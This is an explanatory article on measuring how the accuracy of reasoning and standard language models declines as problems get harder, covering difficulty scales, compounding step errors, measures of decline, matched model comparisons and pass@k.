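# Do reasoning language models hold up better than standard models on harder inputs, and how is difficulty rated?

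## Reasoning models, standard models and graded difficulty

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since late 2024, developers have also offered reasoning models, which write out lengthy working before they answer. Researchers often give both kinds of model the same problems, sorted from easy to hard, and report that the reasoning models lose less accuracy as the problems get harder. The result matters mainly as evidence about generalisation, which here means whether a model has learned a method that also works on problems harder than those in its training.

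A comparison of reasoning and standard models on harder inputs needs to define "reasoning" and "harder" carefully. Reasoning is now often a setting on a model rather than a separate model, and "harder" can mean at least three different things.

### Standard models and their early failures

A standard model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, answers without a long trained phase of reasoning. It may still write out steps when asked, and a prompt as short as "Let's think step by step" is often enough. Researchers call the resulting text a chain of thought. A standard model has not been heavily trained to make that text end in correct answers.

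Concern about harder inputs began with these models. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks whose size they could increase: multiplying long numbers, solving logic grid puzzles (who lives in which house and drinks what), and picking numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two adjacent ones. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and GPT-4 got 59%. As the problems grew, accuracy fell to near zero on all three tasks. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It did very well on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training included worked solutions.

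Part of Dziri and colleagues' explanation was that the models matched fragments of calculation they had met before. The other part was that errors accumulate. If each step independently goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that is about 90% for ten steps, 37% for a hundred and almost zero for a thousand. A second version of the argument allows for recovery from a mistake with probability at most c, which makes the upper limit on success in very long problems c/(c + ε) instead of zero. They took c to be far smaller than ε because they considered only lucky recoveries. The forecast of near-total failure therefore depends on assuming that models don't catch their own mistakes, which was reasonable for the models of 2023 but describes later ones poorly.

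### How training produces a reasoning model

Developers usually create reasoning models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as training on tasks with verifiable outcomes, such as mathematics, and notes that it does not need the human feedback an earlier method required. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

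DeepSeek trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program marked them by comparing the final result with the known one or by running the code against test cases, and it gave a further reward for putting the working between a pair of tags before the answer. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0. Ignoring the formatting reward, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the text of high-scoring answers more likely and that of low-scoring answers less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at once. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns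 nothing from them, so it learns from problems it solves only some of the time.

Apart from the tags, this stage did not reward any feature of the model's working. The working still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to check its steps, reconsider them and try alternative approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This stage produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 had further training, some on example conversations and some on human preferences, so practice on checkable answers is not the only difference between it and its base model.

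### Thinking tokens and effort settings

Thinking tokens are the units of text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. OpenAI's developer guide puts the number between a few hundred and tens of thousands, depending on the problem. OpenAI's customers pay for these tokens but cannot read them. A sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* shows 312 thinking tokens in an output of 348. On a set of logic puzzles, *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 5,350 hidden tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview, while GPT-4o, a standard model, wrote about 540 tokens of reasoning. The two models therefore differ in how much they write as well as in type.

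An effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts them all, and Anthropic's run from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A Claude model still reasons about sufficiently difficult problems at low effort, and it may skip reasoning on some requests even at the highest effort. The amount of reasoning can therefore differ between a test's easy and hard questions even when the setting is the same.

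It has also become harder to switch reasoning off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept the "none" setting, and thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Users can still turn it off in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, at high effort or below. As a result, fewer of the strongest models can be run both with and without reasoning than a year or two ago.

### The accuracy curve

An accuracy curve plots accuracy against difficulty for one model under fixed conditions. The puzzles of Lin and colleagues give a ready example. Each has N houses and M attributes, such as the occupant's name or favourite drink, and the clues leave exactly one valid arrangement out of (N!)ᴹ. Three houses with four attributes allow 1,296 arrangements. Six houses with six attributes allow more than 10¹⁷. Lin and colleagues made 1,000 puzzles, 40 at each of 25 sizes, and sorted them into four groups.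 These are the percentages solved by one reasoning model and two standard models of that time:

| Possible arrangements | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (standard) | GPT-4o (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 80.0 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 95.7 | 28.9 | 19.6 |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 73.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Over 10 billion | 28.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

From the smallest puzzles to the next group, R1 loses 2.7 points and GPT-4o loses 60.4, so R1 clearly declines more slowly there. Between the two largest groups, R1 loses 45 points and GPT-4o loses 2, because GPT-4o's score was already near zero. Over the whole range, R1 loses 69.9 points and GPT-4o loses 79.5, a small difference given how much the shapes of their curves differ.

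### Three things called difficulty

The horizontal axis is harder to interpret than the vertical one, because "difficulty" may mean the length of the input, the number of steps a solution needs, or the chance that a given solver fails.

The length of a problem can be unrelated to the number of steps needed to solve it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Going from five disks to ten raises the minimum from 31 moves to 1,023, but only one number in the question needs to change. Looking up a name in a long directory involves a lot of input but very few steps.

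In most test sets, input length and proof depth rise together, so a decline in accuracy is easily attributed to the wrong one. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) first attributed nearly all of the decline to length (a coefficient of −1.48) and almost none to depth (−0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero). This split was unreliable because length and depth overlapped. On new problems that held length fixed across depths, the two had comparable effects (−0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth). These coefficients are on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

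Other work that separates the two also finds that both matter. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), accuracy falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the expected number of steps, so each tenfold increase in steps lowers accuracy by about the same number of points. Input length makes little difference up to about a hundred tokens, after which accuracy drops sharply. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles with separate controls for length, intrinsic difficulty and distracting material, and finds that length was a dominant constraint on the 22 reasoning models tested. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) reports that models fail more often on mathematics problems with longer statements or longer reference solutions. It leaves open whether length itself causes the failures or merely accompanies harder mathematics.

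The chance of failure differs from both because it depends on the problem and the solver together. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same compounding rule as *Faith and Fate*, but solves for the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, its success rate falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. This gain of 0.9 percentage points per step lets the model complete about ten times as many steps at any given success rate.

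Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving models a list of words, a number for each word, and instructions on which numbers to add up. DeepSeek-V3 without a chain of thought failed at even four steps in one go, while R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 with thinking managed over 2,100. The rule is only a rough guide, since per-step accuracy was not constant. Standard models made more mistakes when the input included their earlier ones, but the researchers did not find this effect in thinking models. The number of steps a model can manage also differs between types of puzzle. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that nearly always solved a 31-move puzzle of one kind but failed an 11-move puzzle of another.

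The problems that models fail can also differ from the ones people find hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with increasing reasoning budgets. As the budget rose, the model's failures matched the problems people find hard less closely, because it began to solve many of them.

Someone has to put numbers on the axis, and there are four places to get them:

- Generated difficulty is a parameter of the program that makes the problems, such as the number of houses in a grid puzzle.
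- Human difficulty comes from people's error rates or solving times, or from labels that people assign, as in *m2sv* (2026), where several annotators judged how hard it was to match a street photograph to a map.
- Response-based difficulty comes from which models got an item right; *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses one minus the average accuracy of all the models under test.
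- Model-rated difficulty is the answer a language model gives when someone asks it how hard an item is.

A problem generator can directly control a problem's length or number of steps. Test results estimate the chance of failure, but only for the people or models tested.

### Three answers in the literature

Some studies find that reasoning models decline more slowly than standard models as problems get harder. *TRIP-Evaluate* (2026), a benchmark of transportation problems, is a typical example. Between its medium and hard items, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-3-flash-preview lost about 14 and 21 percentage points, while the standard models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-max lost about 45 and 42. These gaps are large, but they come from a single run and from models that differ in many ways besides reasoning.

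Other studies used harder problems and found that reasoning models decline later than standard models but just as completely. Shojaee and colleagues concluded this from their puzzles. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, reached a similar conclusion by asking models to find paths through networks. Reasoning models did well up to a certain level of difficulty, after which their accuracy dropped abruptly.

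There is also evidence that the answer depends on the task and on how one measures difficulty and decline. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), where models must solve chained problems with unfamiliar tools, reasoning models did not always beat standard models. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 90% on the easiest tier and 60% on the hardest, while people scored 98.3% and 80%.

The clearest case again comes from Rameshkumar and colleagues, who first tested models on an existing set of network problems. Its makers had labelled it "hard" because the networks had many nodes, but a large network can need almost no searching. On this set, R1 scored 96% and looked almost immune to difficulty, while V3, the standard model from the same base, scored 79%. Rameshkumar and colleagues then rated difficulty by "lookahead", the number of rounds of search a solver needs before it can be sure of the next step.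 The average lookahead was below 2 on the "hard" set. Their own problems ranged from 2 to 800, and the abrupt drop appeared there.

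## Deciding what "degrades more slowly" means

Two researchers can look at the same two accuracy curves and disagree about which model declines more slowly, because there are several reasonable ways to measure decline.

### Four measures of decline

In an invented test with three levels of difficulty, a standard model scores 90%, 60% and 20% from easiest to hardest, and a reasoning model scores 98%, 85% and 50%. A model's accuracy is a(d) at difficulty d, a₁ on the easiest level and a₂ on the hardest.

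| Measure | Formula | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | a₁ − a₂ | 70 | 48 |
| Share of starting accuracy lost | (a₁ − a₂)/a₁ | 78% | 49% |
| Fall in log-odds | ln(a₁/(1 − a₁)) − ln(a₂/(1 − a₂)) | 3.58 | 3.89 |
| Difficulty at which accuracy crosses 50% | the d where a(d) = 0.5 | about level 2.25 | level 3 |

The reasoning model does better on three of the measures but falls slightly further in log-odds. Points lost is the easiest measure to interpret because it is the number of extra wrong answers per hundred problems. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. The reasoning model's odds of a right answer fall from 49 to 1 to even, a 49-fold drop, while the standard model's fall from 9 to 1 to 1 to 4, a 36-fold drop. Log-odds are a natural unit in testing because in the Rasch model, a standard way of relating test-takers to questions, everyone's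 log-odds drop by the same amount between an easy question and a hard one.

The reasoning model's larger total fall in log-odds comes entirely from the drop between the first two levels, as it leaves the region near 100%. It loses 2.16 there, while the standard model loses 1.79. Between the last two levels, the reasoning model loses 1.73 and the standard model loses 1.79.

The 50% crossing measures how far a model gets, not how steeply its curve falls. Memory research offers a way to compare steepness along the same axis. In *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, Loftus (1985) asked how long people's recall takes to drop from one chosen level to a lower one. For models, the equivalent is the rise in difficulty that takes each model's score from, say, 85% to 50%. In the example, the reasoning model's score falls that far over exactly one difficulty level, and the standard model's over about 1.08,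 assuming straight lines between its scores. By this measure, the two curves are about equally steep, but the reasoning model's decline starts later.

Loftus explained the idea with two lumps of radioactive material, one twice the weight of the other. The large lump loses more weight per day, but once it has decayed to the small lump's starting weight, it loses weight exactly as the small lump did. The two curves are therefore the same curve shifted in time.

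Memory researchers have long argued over whether people who learn something better also forget it more slowly, partly because they measured forgetting in different ways. In *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, Wixted (1990) illustrated the problem with two invented curves for the number of items remembered after time t: 6e^(−0.5t) + 4 and 4e^(−0.5t) + 1. Forgetting on the first curve is faster if measured by items lost per unit of time, slower if measured by the time taken to fall through any range of scores that both curves cover, and equally fast if measured by half-life, the time taken to lose half of what will eventually be lost.

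Memory researchers still disagree about how to compare rates of forgetting. In *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala (2024) give the example of two groups who study ten items. One group's recall drops from eight items to six and the other's from four to two. Both lose two items, but that is 25% of what the first group recalled and 50% of what the second did. Rivera-Lares and her colleagues count items because percentage losses depend on where a group starts. The drops in log-odds are also equal (0.98 each), because 80% and 60% are as far above 50% as 20% and 40% are below it.

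### Errors that accumulate over many steps

The choice of difficulty axis also matters, as the compounding rule in *Faith and Fate* shows. If a solver gets each step right with constant probability p, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. A solver with p = 0.999 can therefore take about ten times as many steps as one with p = 0.99 before its success rate falls to the same level.

When the number of steps is plotted on a linear axis, the better solver's curve is ten times as wide, so it declines more slowly. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal distance multiplies the number of steps by the same factor, the two curves have the same shape, but the better solver's is further to the right. The number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi is nearly a logarithmic axis, since each extra disk roughly doubles the moves. Ten times as many steps therefore corresponds to only log₂(10), or about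 3.3, more disks.

| Disks | Minimum moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0% | 13% |

The two solvers differ only in how often they make mistakes. Between five and eight disks, the weaker one loses about 65 points and the stronger one about 20. Between eight and eleven disks, the weaker one loses only 8 and the stronger one about 65. A study that stopped at eight disks would therefore find that the stronger solver declines more slowly, and one that started at eight would find the opposite.

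*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same model to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Ord used data from the evaluation group METR and measured difficulty by the time a person needs for the task. Under a constant error rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those where it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord also pointed out that this smooth exponential decline looks S-shaped on a logarithmic axis, so an apparent cliff in such a plot doesn't prove that there is a sudden threshold.

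In practice, error rates are often not constant. In the adding task of Sinha and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, answering without thinking, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns. Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, but this was only part of the cause, because accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even when the researchers gave models a flawless record of earlier answers. Thinking models don't become more error-prone after earlier mistakes, so a standard model's curve on long tasks may differ from a reasoning model's in shape as well as position.

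A constant-error curve can fit well even when the error rate is changing. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older or smaller models on four kinds of multi-step task. The constant-error curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal's projections for other benchmarks are less trustworthy. At the stated average reliability of 0.61 per step, the formula gives a success rate of about 2% after eight steps, but the paper gives 42%.

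A success curve can also make a constant error rate appear to fall. Ord later abandoned the assumption of a constant rate, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success curves cannot establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%. Average success is then 63% for ten-step tasks and 31% for fifty-step tasks. If every task is assumed to have the same risk, the error rate appears to be 4.6% per step over the first ten steps and 1.8% over the next forty, though it never changes within any task.

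Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. If each step has the same chance p of success, two independent attempts at an n-step problem both succeed with probability (pⁿ)², the same as one attempt at a 2n-step problem. If pairs of short attempts succeed more often than single long ones, the error rate per step is rising, provided the mix of difficult and easy tasks is the same at both lengths. The rise may come late in the problem, or a longer problem may make every step harder.

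Zhao found evidence that longer problems make individual steps harder, even for reasoning models. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. An accuracy curve over problem length therefore reflects both the larger number of steps and the higher chance of failing at each one.

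### Ceilings, floors and guessing

Scores near the top or bottom of the scale distort every measure. In Mittal's tool-using task, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B both scored 100% when the task took two steps, but 7% and 87% at eight steps. A test with only two-step tasks would not have shown this 80-point difference. At the other end of the scale, Llama-3.2-1B scored zero at every length, so counting points lost would rank it as the most robust of the nine models.

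Log-odds are undefined when accuracy is exactly 0% or 100%. Statisticians often handle this by adding half a success and half a failure to the count, but the result then depends on the number of problems in the test. A perfect score gives log-odds of 3.4 on 15 problems and 5.3 on 100.

Guessing lets a model score above zero even when it knows none of the answers. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance g of being right, its accuracy is a = g + (1 − g)k, so k = (a − g)/(1 − g). On yes-or-no questions, g is one half, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% means a fall in k from 80% to 20%. Accuracy drops by a third, while the share of answers the model knows drops by three quarters. The 50% crossing is also uninformative on these questions, because a model that knows nothing scores 50% by guessing. A model that knows half the answers scores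 75%, so that is the threshold to use instead.

Chance level matters in some tests of proof planning too. The correction for chance assumes that a model always guesses when it doesn't have the answer, but a model that runs out of tokens before answering can score below chance.

### Differences that a change of scale can remove

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, treat ceilings and floors as signs of a deeper problem. Researchers are usually interested in accuracy as a sign of something else, such as how well a model reasons, but nobody knows how that quantity translates into a percentage of right answers. Wagenmakers and colleagues give the example of a 100-kilometre drive, where going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

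The argument goes back to Loftus (1978), *On interpretation of interactions*, which describes an imaginary memory experiment. Recall drops between 5 and 20 seconds in two conditions, and it drops further in one of them. Whether the larger drop means faster forgetting depends on how the chance of recalling a memory relates to its quality. Loftus drew four possible relations, in all of which the chance of recall always rises with quality. Forgetting in the condition with the larger drop was faster under two of them, equally fast under one, and slower under the other.

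An interaction is a difference between two differences, such as one model losing more accuracy than another. Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if some rescaling that keeps the scores in order makes it disappear. With two models and two difficulty levels, only a crossover can't be removed. One kind of crossover occurs when the reasoning model is worse on easy problems and better on hard ones. In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) express the rule differently, saying that the smallest of the three effects in such a comparison is always uninterpretable. Between the easiest and hardest levels of the invented test, the interaction is the smallest effect at 11 points, compared with average effects of 59 points for difficulty and 19 for the choice of model.

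Adding difficulty levels does not help if there are only two models, both decline throughout, and one stays ahead. In the invented example, replacing the scores 98, 90, 85, 60, 50 and 20 with 4, 3, 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0 keeps their order, but both models now lose exactly 3.

How seriously to take this depends on how strange the new scale has to be. A rescaling can also equalise the declines in the grid-puzzle results of Lin and colleagues, but it must count DeepSeek-R1's fall from 98.4% to 95.7% as equal to GPT-4o's fall from 80.0% to 19.6%. Few people would accept such a scale, and R1 also falls less in log-odds over that range (1.02 against 2.80). The reasoning model's slower decline there is therefore fairly convincing even though a rescaling can remove it, while the difference of 0.31 log-odds in the invented example is not convincing.

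Adding a third model makes a stricter test possible. Loftus gives a table of invented scores that one can read as three models on easy, medium and hard problems:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Middle model | 65 | 50 | 45 |
| Weakest model | 55 | 35 | 10 |

The best model scores higher on medium problems than the middle model does on easy ones (70 against 65), and the middle model scores higher on hard problems than the weakest does on medium ones (45 against 35). If rising difficulty lowered every model's performance by the same amount on some underlying scale, these two results would imply that the best model scores higher on hard problems than the weakest does on easy ones. It scores lower (50 against 55), so no rescaling of the scores can make the three models' declines equal. Four models tested at five difficulty levels allow 40 such checks,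 though some will fail by chance when scores are noisy.

A finding that two models decline equally can depend on the scale used to measure performance, just as a finding of unequal declines can. Economists often assume that two groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount without some policy. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) proved that this assumption holds under every order-preserving rescaling only if the whole distribution of outcomes meets a much stronger condition.

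Comparing curves along the difficulty axis, as Loftus proposed in 1985, avoids the problem with the accuracy scale, because rescaling accuracy moves both curves up or down together without changing the horizontal distances between them. The method needs curves that cover some of the same accuracy levels, and it becomes unreliable near the floor, where a small error in accuracy means a large error in difficulty. It also depends on the spacing of the difficulty scale, as the example of moves and disks showed. If the levels are "easy", "medium" and "hard", the scale is ordinal, meaning it gives an order but no distances, so a statement about how many levels a model takes to decline means little.

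### The measures applied to graph problems

*GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on which the measures disagree. Its benchmark has 24 types of problem about graphs, which are networks of points and links, such as finding the shortest path between two points. The paper tests eight models on 10,000 problems each, once per problem. The table shows one standard model and three reasoning models, with declines calculated from the published accuracies.

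| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Points lost | Share lost | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (standard) | 60.54 | 28.94 | 31.6 | 52% | 1.33 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 85.62 | 38.46 | 47.2 | 55% | 2.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.32 | 64.10 | 32.2 | 33% | 2.69 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 98.66 | 75.09 | 23.6 | 24% | 3.20 |

QwQ-32B loses more accuracy than GPT-4o in points, share and log-odds, so a reasoning model can decline faster than a standard one on this benchmark by all three measures. It is still the more accurate of the two on both sets. DeepSeek-R1 loses about as many points as GPT-4o and a smaller share of its accuracy, but twice as much in log-odds. The o3-mini model loses the least in points and share but the most in log-odds. Only GPT-4o and QwQ-32B drop below 50% on the hard set. The benchmark has two difficulty levels with no measured distance between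 them, so it can't show at what difficulty the two models cross 50%.

None of these is a matched pair. QwQ-32B and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in much more than reasoning, so the table cannot show that reasoning caused the steeper fall.

The split between easy and hard is also rough. Four types of problem always count as hard and two always count as easy. For the rest, problems on dense graphs, which have many links, are hard and the others are easy. The eight models averaged 83.4% on a "hard" task, deciding whether a dense graph has a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, but 52.7% on an "easy" one, finding the centre of a tree-shaped graph. The route question has a yes-or-no answer, so guessing helps, and "yes" is usually right for a dense graph. Both always-easy types are also yes-or-no questions, so guessing raises the easy scores of weak models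 the most and makes their declines from easy to hard look steeper.

### What to report

A comparison should show each model's accuracy at every difficulty level, along with the number of problems at that level and the chance of guessing correctly. A single figure for the decline depends too much on the easiest and hardest levels tested. The levels should get hard enough that every model stops scoring near the maximum, and the models' accuracy ranges should preferably overlap.

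Each accuracy figure needs a confidence interval, especially near 0% and 100%. Mittal used the Wilson interval, which works better at those extremes than the usual plus-or-minus formula. If the reasoning model's 98% in the invented example came from 100 problems, its 95% Wilson interval would be 93.0% to 99.5%. That uncertainty alone means the fall to 50% could be anywhere from 43 to 49.5 points, still well below the standard model's 70-point fall. In log-odds, the same fall could be anywhere from 2.6 to 5.2, so the gap between the reasoning model's 3.89 and the standard model's 3.58 is no evidence of a difference. When both models answer the same problems, researchers can resample those problems to get an interval for the difference between the two declines.

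A comparison needs at least two measures. Points lost and the fall in log-odds make a good pair because they treat high scores very differently. Where the difficulty scale has meaningful units, it is also worth reporting the difficulty at which each model's accuracy crosses 50%, and how much difficulty must increase for its accuracy to fall from one fixed level to another. If a reasoning model loses fewer points but more log-odds, "declines more slowly" is too strong, and the report should give both numbers.

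## Choosing the models and giving them equal conditions

If one model's performance declines less than another's on harder inputs, that is evidence about reasoning only if the models are otherwise similar. Their training may differ in other ways, or one may have been allowed more tokens to work out its answers.

### Same model, same base or unrelated models

Studies pair reasoning and standard models in three ways:

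| Design | Example | What differs | What a gap can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model at different effort settings | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking | Thinking tokens, and often the prompt format | The effect of long reasoning in a model already trained to use it |
| Two models from one base | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | All training after the base model, plus thinking tokens | The joint effect of training and extra computation |
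| Unrelated models grouped by type | GPT-4o and QwQ-32B | Almost everything | Which models do better, but not why |

Comparing one model at different settings keeps its weights (the numbers it learned in training) fixed, but it can't measure the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training at every setting. If the training also improved the model's short answers, the gap between the settings understates the training's effect.

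Switching thinking off may not stop the reasoning. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, disabled thinking in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and still found explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions, though they counted even a single step of calculation as reasoning. The switches also differ between companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares thinking settings in five families of models while keeping the weights fixed, but the settings are "none" and "medium" effort for OpenAI's model and "minimal" and "low" for Google's. Even within one model, the switch can change more than the reasoning. Qwen3's template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's question, is different when thinking is off (*Entertain, then Cancel*, 2026).

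Comparing two models built from the same base shows the combined effect of all their later training, which for DeepSeek-R1 includes training on example conversations and human preferences. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made a cleaner comparison by testing models just before and just after reinforcement learning, with the same prompts, sampling settings and token limit. *Entertain, then Cancel* tests versions saved after each stage of training, which can show at what stage a behaviour appears.

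Models in the same family may still have been trained differently. The Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters learned from the outputs of larger models, a method called distillation, while the 32-billion-parameter model went through the full reinforcement learning process. Comparing a small Qwen3 model with the 32-billion one therefore changes both size and training. Some families also release their "thinking" and "instruct" versions as separate models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) leaves one such family, OLMo 3.1, out of its on-off comparison for that reason.

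Reasoning models tend to be newer than standard ones, so a difference between the two groups may be due to age rather than reasoning, even when averaged over many unrelated models. Comparing reasoning and standard models from the same family helps. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) does this wherever both versions exist among its 15 open models of similar size.

Combining designs is more informative. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) ran a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, both normally and with its thinking section already filled in with one sentence stating that the thinking was finished, so that it went straight to a written solution. They also ran Qwen-32B-Instruct, a standard model with the same architecture.

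On two tests of formal mathematical proof, the reasoning model did about as well with thinking turned off, using less than a third as many tokens. It did much better than the standard model in both modes, so its advantage on these tests came mostly from training, not from long reasoning while answering. Comparing only the two modes would have shown almost no benefit from reasoning, while someone comparing only the two models could have attributed the advantage to the thinking tokens. On competition mathematics and programming, however, thinking did improve the accuracy of single attempts. The reasoning model was distilled from R1, so the result may not carry over to models trained directly by reinforcement learning.

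### Many short attempts against one long one

A reasoning model may write ten times as many tokens as a standard model on the same problem. Researchers can test whether it uses those tokens better by giving the standard model several attempts that add up to the same number of tokens. They usually score the attempts by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate for that problem is

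pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Suppose a reasoning model writes 8,000 tokens on a problem and a standard model writes 500, so the standard model can make 16 attempts with the same number of tokens. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, at least one succeeds 97% of the time, compared with 15% if each has a 1% chance. Repeated attempts can therefore help a standard model a lot on moderately hard problems but little on very hard ones.

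Average accuracy is not enough to calculate pass@k. A model that averages 20% has a pass@16 of 97% if it has a 20% chance on every problem, but only 20% if it always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. Token budgets also need to match at each level of difficulty, since reasoning models usually write more on harder problems. If the reasoning model averages 1,000 tokens on easy problems and 20,000 on hard ones, a standard model that writes 500 per attempt should get 2 attempts at each easy problem and 40 at each hard one.

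Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single attempts, but that the original models overtook the trained ones when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher before the training than after it. Because a model can reach a right answer by luck in that many attempts, the researchers read the working for the hardest problems solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 they checked. They left open whether much longer training would change the result.

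*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before the training, the model solved these problems in only 23.5% of attempts on average, but it solved each one at least once within 64 attempts. The training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, although the paper also concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

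### Why pass@k needs a checker

A high pass@k is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct attempt. For formal proofs, a program called Lean does this by checking every step. For code, a good set of tests is almost as reliable. For most other questions, a user with 64 different answers has to choose one without such a check.

Ma and colleagues measured how much accuracy this choice costs. They gave the thinking and non-thinking modes the same token limit per attempt, and chose a final answer by a vote that gave more weight to answers the model was confident in. These are the percentages of problems solved on three mathematics competitions:

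| Competition | Off: any attempt right | Off: chosen answer right | On: any attempt right | On: chosen answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 92.5 | 77.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.3 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 30.0 |

With thinking off, voting kept most of the pass@k score on the AMC, the easiest of the three benchmarks, but less than two thirds of it on either AIME. Voting works badly on hard problems because the correct answer is less often the most common one. On AIME 2025, the non-thinking mode led by nearly 14 points in pass@k but by only 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30, after voting. Pass@k accuracy curves can therefore make repeated attempts look much more robust to difficulty than they would be for someone who can't check which answers are correct.

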